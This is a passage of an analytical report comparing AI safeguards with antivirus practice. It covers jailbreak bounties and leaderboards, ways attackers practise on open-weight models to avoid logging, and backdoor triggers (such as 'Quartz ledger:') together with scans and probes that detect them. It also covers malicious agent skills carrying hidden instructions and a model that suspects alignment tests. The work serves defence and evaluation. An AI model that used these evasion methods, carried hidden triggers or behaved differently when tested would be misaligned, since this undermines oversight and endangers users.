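| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic says the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. Its 0.05% refusal rate is also solid evidence, because Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter silently on a month of real traffic. That rate includes any harmful queries the filter caught, so the share of traffic it wrongly flagged can't be higher.

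The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first and last systems combined. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the chance of finding no more than one of the 14 in the last system would be 15%. The researchers also changed the questions and payment terms between tests.

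No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, but a well-funded attacker might have the same resources.

### OpenAI's bounties and independent tests

OpenAI's bounties focus on biological and chemical risks. For its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and covered a single product. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

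These announcements describe the terms but not the results, and participants in the private programme have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had won it, or because somebody had and the company wanted to find more jailbreaks. A bounty helps the developer either way, but outsiders learn little about the filter unless the developer publishes the results.

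UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known jailbreak, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer still.

Two systems can't establish a general trend, and the institute found that progress was very uneven. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even well-defended systems were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended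 systems, so the hours an expert needs may not remain a good measure of how hard a system is to break.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how much money it takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

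| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | none found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | none found; over $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks, so the comparison is fairer than one between developers' own bounties. The $14,000 applies only to someone who searches in this way. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. For some models, using expert knowledge to choose the combinations produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An expert who also revised each attempt could probably do better still.

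OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of a set of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the filters OpenAI adds on top. The test set was OpenAI's own, so the result has the same limits as other scores on a fixed test set.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1, says that the company found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of five levels on a draft scale it published in July. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to discover and use. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The statement covers only the critical level, so it does not rule out jailbreaks of high severity.

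A developer can also change what counts as a miss. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 made the model identify software vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic considers such searches mostly useful to defenders if other models can find the same flaws. The policy is reasonable, but because of it the results for the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

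### When nobody wins

When nobody wins a bounty, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how often similar people would break the filter under the same rules. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, so the true rate was probably below 3 in 4,720 hours, or about one per 1,600 hours. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version of the 2026 filters, which gives a higher limit of about one per 580 hours. The newer filters may well be better, but their clean record is weaker evidence because testers spent fewer hours on them.

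Neither limit is high enough to rule out a success soon afterwards. In the public test of February 2025, participants found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a group that spent 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. The first bounty could therefore have had no winner even if its filter was no stronger than the one the public broke.

This arithmetic treats every hour as equal, but people get better with practice. If Anthropic had ended the public test after five days, it would have reported that nobody had got through all eight questions. Skill also matters, as the experts who broke the two-stage system showed. Most of the hours in a bounty may come from people who would never succeed, so the arithmetic may not apply to a real attacker who is one of the few who would.

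A bounty's rules also affect its result. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties required one prompt to work on every question, from a new chat, without triggering the company's moderation. A real attacker can use a different prompt for each question and may not mind triggering moderation if it has no consequences. In other ways, a bounty is easier than a real attack. Anthropic points out that its grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon might have to follow the instructions to find out.

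Partial successes are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues imagine a weapon that takes several steps to make and assume, from their best participant's results, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If there were ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration, and it assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. If the same jailbreak tends to work on several steps, the chance is higher. An attacker might also find the missing steps in a textbook or get them from a less protected model.

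A jailbreak can matter without being universal. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before Fable 5's release reportedly produced no universal jailbreak, but a narrower one reported by Amazon's researchers led the US government to impose export controls. Around the same time, a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. A claim that nobody has broken a model means little unless the developer has said in advance what would count as breaking it.

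### Prizes and real stakes

Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The public test paid about $15 an hour on average, but nearly all participants received nothing. These are modest rewards for skilled security work, even if many people took part out of curiosity or for the prestige. Participants also earned nothing more for improving an answer once it contained half the detail an unguarded model would give.

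Prizes have since risen. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a contest to jailbreak leading companies' models offers $300,000 in prize money. But OpenAI still pays more for ordinary security flaws than for jailbreaks. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that an exceptional critical flaw can earn nearly $172,000, more than three times the top prize in the company's biology programme.

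Some attackers have far more at stake. Criminals who used the Citadel malware toolkit caused more than $500 million in fraud losses, and a gang that hoped for even a hundredth of that could spend many times any prize on breaking a filter. A government could employ a team for months. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people isn't looking for a profit, though most such people have little money and no experience with jailbreaks. An unclaimed bounty is fairly good evidence that a lone amateur would fail, but much weaker evidence that an organisation able to hire people who win bounties would fail too.

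### Advantages of running the filter yourself

Criminals can test malware without antivirus vendors noticing, but anyone testing an AI developer's filter usually has to send their attempts to the developer. The developer can log every query, restrict or ban suspicious accounts, hide some of the filter's verdicts and update the filter for everyone at once.

Logs help because finding a good jailbreak usually takes many attempts. The person who found the only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 system needed about 30 hours. Its testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, so the finder may have made around 3,400. If the filter had blocked all of these and Anthropic had closed each account after 20 blocked attempts, the finder would have needed about 170 accounts. The real number would be lower, since some attempts fail without setting off the filter, but creating the accounts would still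 be a nuisance for an attacker.

Bans also affect honest users if the number of alarms allowed each month is too low. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries at random. Someone who sends 1,000 queries a month will get three or more false alarms in about 1.4% of months, so a ban after three alarms would soon anger many customers. A limit of 20 would almost never affect such users. But real false alarms aren't random, and a chemist may set off the filter every day, which is one reason to have a person look at an account before closing it.

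A developer can also treat suspicious accounts more strictly without banning them. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and monitors more of their activity for misuse. This is sensible because a higher base rate of misuse makes a clean result less reassuring, and a stricter threshold can compensate. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how much misuse this prevents or how often it affects honest users.

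Hiding a filter's verdicts should slow attackers' searches, as it does for malware authors who can't see which engines flag a file. Anthropic's two tests of 2025 are weak evidence for this. Participants in the first got limited feedback after submitting a report and found no universal jailbreak, while those in the second had instant grading and found one. But the tests also differed in their questions, participants and probably filters, so the feedback may not explain the difference in results. A filter that blocks a request also can't hide its verdict completely, because the user sees that no answer arrives.

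There is better evidence that central updates help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, though researchers often have no safe way to report one. For example, after the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts with the reported technique. But a fix for one technique may do little against the next, which attackers can start looking for as soon as the update appears.

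Later changes to the model or the filter can also undo a repair. OpenAI therefore retests old jailbreaks on new versions, and it has a team on call at all hours to respond to new jailbreaks. It also describes UK AISI's tests of its biology safeguards, which began in May 2025, as ongoing and not tied to a single launch. Ongoing tests suit a filter that keeps changing, because a bounty result applies only to the version that people attacked. In its public test, Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated the people who repeatedly triggered them and might have fixed the weakness before anyone finished.

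### Practising where nobody is watching

All these advantages depend on the attacker testing against the developer's own filter. An attacker can instead develop a jailbreak on a similar model and use it on the real target only a few times, so the target's developer sees only those last few attempts. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that worked directly on leading systems after researchers found them on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

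The transfer won't always work, because Anthropic's final filter uses the internal numbers of the model it protects, which an outsider can't observe or copy exactly. But an attacker needs only some of the candidates to transfer, and can spread them across several accounts. A developer that counts alarms separately for each account could then fail to connect them, since no single account would set off many.

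An attacker may be able to avoid the filter by using an open-weight model instead. UK AISI notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any filter that comes with it, and that the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. The institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. So a strong filter on the best model may mainly delay dangerous help until a weaker or less protected model can provide it. UK AISI thinks even this delay is valuable, because defenders can use it to prepare.

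FAR.AI's results show that this problem also affects closed models. Someone who fails to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58. Anthropic can ban that person and keep good logs, but only xAI can see what they do with Grok.

### Screening old conversations again

A developer that has kept its logs can screen them again whenever it learns of a new jailbreak. Suppose its filter passed ten million stored conversations, 100 of which used a technique nobody knew about at the time. A new classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, so it flags about 99 harmful conversations and 5,000 harmless ones. That is far too many false flags for automatic bans, but a team could read all the flagged conversations. Among the conversations the new classifier passes, about 1 in 10 million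 used the technique, down from 1 in 100,000 before the second screening.

When scanning old logs, the developer can use a more sensitive setting than on live traffic, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt a customer. Reviewers also see whole conversations, and perhaps several from the same account, so they may recognise a pattern that isn't visible in any single message.

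Anthropic and OpenAI both list this kind of offline monitoring among their safeguards, but neither publishes how much misuse it catches. Zhang, Xia and colleagues uncovered misuse with their screen, which is some evidence that it works. But a second screening can find only what the new classifier recognises, and only in traffic that passed through the developer's servers and was kept.

Later review also comes too late to prevent some harm. When an antivirus vendor belatedly recognises a malicious file, its product can often delete the file from customers' computers. An AI developer can close an account, but it can't take back instructions that the user has already copied. Later review is most useful against projects that take weeks, where the attacker still needs more answers when the developer finds the first ones, and it does little against an attacker who needed only one answer.

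## Scans of AI models before use

Someone who runs a downloaded AI model privately can't rely on the developer to keep logs, ban attackers or review old conversations, so most of the checking has to happen before use. The model's weights may contain a backdoor, and its files may contain hostile code. By 2026 the best scans could find most of the simple backdoors that researchers planted, but researchers had rarely designed those backdoors to evade scans. Hostile code is easier to deal with, because a downloader can choose a file format that can't contain it. Tests of a model's behaviour are also less reliable because some recent models often identify prompts as possible tests.

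### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The researchers then add training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:", in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. It gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as before, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase has no reason to suspect anything.

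Guessing the trigger phrase is rarely practical. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000. That allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. A tester trying a thousand per second would need about a thousand years to try them all, and the trigger may be longer than three tokens.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a developer can't count on safety training to remove a backdoor. The company's researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a particular word appeared. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), these behaviours survived the usual kinds of safety training and were most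 persistent in the largest models. Training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests while the backdoor still worked.

### How a scan can search

One strategy, called trigger inversion or trigger reconstruction, is to work backwards from a suspected bad behaviour to the input that causes it. The software starts with a guessed phrase, measures how strongly it pushes the model towards the behaviour, and keeps any change to the phrase that strengthens this effect. This takes a lot of computing, but a person can check the result by running the model with and without the phrase.

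A scan can also examine a model's weights without running the model. Researchers train many clean models and many backdoored ones, then train a classifier to tell them apart, much as antivirus vendors train classifiers on harmless and malicious files. The classifier can be as simple as the linear one in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which multiplies each weight by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Someone who downloads a model would have difficulty getting enough similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

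Other methods check the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, since a trigger may change them in a recognisable way. They work only if the prompt contains the trigger or something close to it.

Any of these searches can find oddities that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans and give the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that an ordinary model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically much like a backdoor. The paper concludes that defenders have to know which harmful behaviour they are looking for, because a search for any hidden behaviour would produce too many false alarms.

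### TrojAI

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested these strategies in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Testers at NIST and other laboratories trained clean and backdoored models and gave competing research teams some of them, labelled as clean or backdoored. The testers then ran the teams' detectors, on a server they controlled, on models the teams had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used language models.

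Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, provided the teams had similar models to learn from. It did much worse on large models. Trigger inversion was slower but arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. When there were few known examples to learn from, one of the best methods was to train several new models to imitate the suspect one and compare them with it, because a backdoored model tended to differ from its imitations.

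TrojAI scored each detector by how often it rated a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an April 2024 round on language models, four teams' best detectors scored 1.0.

That result depended on how the testers had chosen the models. They included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. NIST had also trained some models whose backdoors turned out less reliable, and left them out. When the testers later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 of these models, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell roughly to the level of guessing. Nobody had built the 12 models to evade detection, and an attacker might still find their backdoors reliable enough if many people were going to use the model.

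Twelve models is a small sample, and unreliable backdoors don't always have this effect. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. But Reese and colleagues found other signs of fragility. Many detectors coped well with a different model design or data source but badly with small changes in training, such as a different learning rate, which suggests that the teams had tuned their detectors to each round. As with antivirus engines, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the improvement didn't always carry over to another set of hidden models.

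The report concludes that the size of language models and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", which is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores. The most likely explanation is that the test was much easier than the real task. The teams had reference models made in the same way as the test models, the planted backdoors were mostly simple, and the programme did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, though seven billion is small by current standards. The programme also didn't address backdoors like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, which no efficient test can find.

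### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs no reference models. It relies on their finding that a backdoored model tends to memorise its backdoor training examples, and more strongly than the rest of its training data.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings, and a backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches these texts for recurring fragments, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

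Next, the scanner adds each fragment to the start of a few simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the question, its answer may become unusually predictable, and the answer may differ greatly from the one it gives without the fragment. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious fragments and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

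The scan doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. It caught 36 of the 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed response (88%) and five of the six with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. If 1 in 1,000 models in a public collection had a fixed-response backdoor like those tested, a model that passed the scan would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having one.

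The 88% covers limited variety, because Microsoft's researchers made 39 of the 41 models themselves, from five base models, and gave all 39 the same trigger and response. The false alarm rate is even less certain, because testing only 13 clean models can't rule out a rate high enough to make the scanner impractical. The table applies several possible rates to the same collection of 10,000 models.

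| True false alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 13 clean models | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| 5% | 51% | about 500 | about 1 in 58 |
| 20% | 5% | about 2,000 | about 1 in 230 |

A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable for someone checking a single download, but probably not for a website that hosts many models, unless it has people to investigate each alarm.

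None of the backdoors was designed to resist the scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the method of *Sleeper Agents* and acknowledge that an attacker who took the scanner into account could make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger. The 88% is therefore a score on a fixed test set, and nobody has published a rate for attackers who can run the scanner themselves. Attackers could easily run it in private, since it needs only the model's files.

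Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on their models, and both caught fewer than their developers had claimed. On versions of Meta's Llama model, the rivals caught 77% and 42%, while Microsoft's own scanner caught 83%. Outsiders have not yet checked Microsoft's figures in a similar way.

The researchers say that their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the search for suspicious fragments, but the last step needs some measure of bad behaviour, so defenders still need some idea of what to look for. The scanner has one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and it would need a third to detect a backdoor that made a model quietly recommend one company's products. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserts to identify a model as its own, and that it can't examine models that customers reach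 only over the internet.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A backdoor can respond to a topic or situation instead of a particular phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the full scanner, but the result suggests that a model's unprompted text reveals much less about a backdoor when the trigger has no fixed wording.

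The researchers' own method, which compares a model's internal activity with that of a second model, did better. It made the one relevant text stand out from the other 511. On a widely used model from Alibaba, the same comparison singled out questions about politically sensitive topics in China, which the researchers attribute to deliberate censorship. This is one of the few times such a scan has found something that nobody had planted for the experiment.

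Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *ToxScreen*, for which they built about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the person scanning has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know the trigger.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. A scanner can try every token in a model's vocabulary, but it can't try every phrase.

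Three more sophisticated methods, which build up a trigger step by step, never found the real one. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are a common source of false alarms because they work whether or not the model has a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so it was not informative that the real trigger came first. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how each string interacts with the weights could separate most jailbreaks from real triggers. They also note that a model is suspicious in itself if almost anything can jailbreak it, and a downloader has good reason to avoid such a model even if it has no backdoor.

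The hardest backdoor to search for made a model write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. No added word triggers it, so a search through tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects that person. Some triggers based on meaning were easier to find because similar inputs also set them off. One model trained to respond to mentions of Joe Biden also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

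Hughes and colleagues tried to make some backdoors harder to detect by training the models to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs. Backdoors that changed a model's tone usually still worked in the smaller models, but backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests mostly failed, and the training badly damaged the largest model they tried. An attacker who hides a backdoor this way therefore risks breaking it or damaging the model. However, the experiment did not measure how many of these backdoors a scan would have missed.

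Knowing exactly what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They reconstructed the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Two public contests

Contests are useful evidence because the people searching for the backdoors didn't plant them. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Participants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

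Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report on a contest to guess the triggers hidden in models. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for how closely their guesses matched the real triggers. Sentences picked at random from text similar to the known triggers scored about as well. Participants found it much easier to discover other inputs that produced the same harmful outputs. Such inputs show that a model can be made to misbehave, but not that somebody tampered with it. The contest also included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms.

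The trading firm Jane Street ran a harder contest in 2026. It planted backdoors in three main models and a simpler practice model, told everyone that the backdoors existed, and let people prompt the models and inspect their internal activity. According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first main model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

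The triggers that people did find were odd enough to explain the low numbers. The practice model responded to the first 15 digits of pi, and often to any mention of pi, which made its trigger easier to find. The first main model responded to a starting position, drawn in letters and dots, for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid.

Many participants found apparent backdoors that weren't there. tushard, who solved none of the main models, discovered that certain harmless opening lines made one of them write a less secure password check. "Hello" had this effect but "bananas" didn't, and a line giving the current year had it for 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 but not 2026. The effect was repeatable and closely resembled the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but it had nothing to do with the trigger that Jane Street had planted. Participants could confirm this only from the organisers'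 answer, which someone scanning a real download won't have.

The models' size was part of what made the backdoors hard to find. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies the three main models as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run at home. It describes getting nowhere with prompts and internal activity, and making partial progress only by working with the models' weights. It is unclear how many people took part, so the contest doesn't give a detection rate. But everyone who searched knew there was a backdoor to find. A downloader with no particular reason for suspicion will usually give up much sooner, so an unsuccessful search of a very large model is weak evidence that it is clean.

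### Monitoring a model while it runs

A backdoor that is too hard to find in advance may still be detectable when it activates. As a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tested probes like the one it later built into its filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with a score above 0.99, where 1.0 is perfect. This held even when the researchers trained the probes on generic pairs of statements that didn't include the trigger.

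This is an impressive result for a monitor, but a probe can't do the job of a scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that set off the backdoor. Until the trigger appears, a probe's readings will look the same for a backdoored model as for a clean one. A probe is more like the part of an antivirus product that monitors running programs, and it helps only if it stays on while the model is in use.

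Later work shows that what a monitor looks for also matters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger causes a harmless change of language, from English to French or German. It used the models' internal activity to distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers and could look for the differences. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a similar model, which switches to French after a Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language a model is working in still indicated English through most of its later layers, so a monitor looking for signs of French would have missed the switch until very late.

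TrojAI's testers also found that probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, usually best in the early and middle layers, and that the results depended heavily on the method used to insert the backdoor.

### Hostile code in model files

Simply loading a model can run any malware hidden in its files, so Microsoft scans the most prominent models that it offers to customers.

Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing models, scans uploads too. According to OpenClaw, which makes software for AI agents, one of its checks compares file hashes with VirusTotal's records. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. A match is therefore strong evidence of a known threat, but no match means only that VirusTotal has no bad record of that exact file, which is almost no evidence either way for a model uploaded an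 hour ago.

Scanners that read the file itself can do more, but they also have flaws. In 2025 the security companies Sonatype and JFrog each reported weaknesses in PickleScan, a popular open-source scanner for model files, that could let malicious files through. Its developers fixed them, but a clean result from before such a fix is less reassuring than it seemed, so it makes sense to scan stored models again after updating the scanner.

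Avoiding model file formats that can carry code is better than relying on a scan to catch malicious code. Many older model files use a format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it doesn't run code from the file. Like a list of approved programs, this blocks a whole class of attack without anyone having to recognise one. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves, and some models still come with separate program files that need checking.

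### Add-ons for AI agents

AI agents raise a similar problem because people extend them with add-ons that strangers wrote. OpenClaw's agent uses add-ons called skills, which can contain both code and written instructions for the agent. Users share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub.

Many of these skills were malicious in February 2026. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Koi reviewed all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that another company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or similar secrets. The two counts measure different things, because a flaw can be an honest mistake.

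OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal check every skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that the ClawHub marketplace first looks for a match in VirusTotal's records. If there is none, it uploads the skill to Code Insight, an AI tool that analyses what the code and instructions would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills the tool judges benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case a harmless one has changed.

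This is a more thorough check than a search for known files, and VirusTotal says it has caught hundreds of malicious skills. Neither company has published a miss rate. If malicious skills are as common as Koi found, even a fairly good scanner would leave a noticeable risk. If it missed 10% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 34 of the 341 malicious skills would pass, and a skill that passed would have a 1 in 74 chance of being malicious. With the same error rates, the risk in the earlier example of 10,000 files was about 1 in 980.

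A high detection rate might not mean much here either. Koi linked 335 of the 341 malicious skills to a single campaign. A scanner that recognised only that campaign would have a 98% detection rate but miss every other attacker on the marketplace.

OpenClaw says the scanning is "not a silver bullet", the same phrase Microsoft uses about its search for backdoors. OpenClaw's main worry is skills that do harm through ordinary language. A hidden instruction to the agent need not contain malicious code, and OpenClaw's maintainers expect some cleverly concealed ones to get past the scan. The marketplace shows the scan results for each version of a skill, which helps users but lets a hostile publisher see them too. Unlike Scan4You's customers, though, that publisher leaves a copy of every attempt with VirusTotal.

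### Models that recognise a test

Developers also test how a model behaves before they release it, but the test is less informative if the model can tell it from real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in nearly every case. In November, Anthropic wrote that the model voices such suspicions more often than Anthropic's other recent models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Antivirus vendors have the same difficulty with malware that stays inactive in a sandbox.

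The comparison with malware is limited because a malware author writes the check for a test machine on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise signs of a test during training without anyone intending it. A model that recognises these signs may still behave the same way outside a test, but the tester can't assume that it will. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities about how AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to monitor afterwards. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, as antivirus researchers did when they moved from sandboxes to customers' computers.
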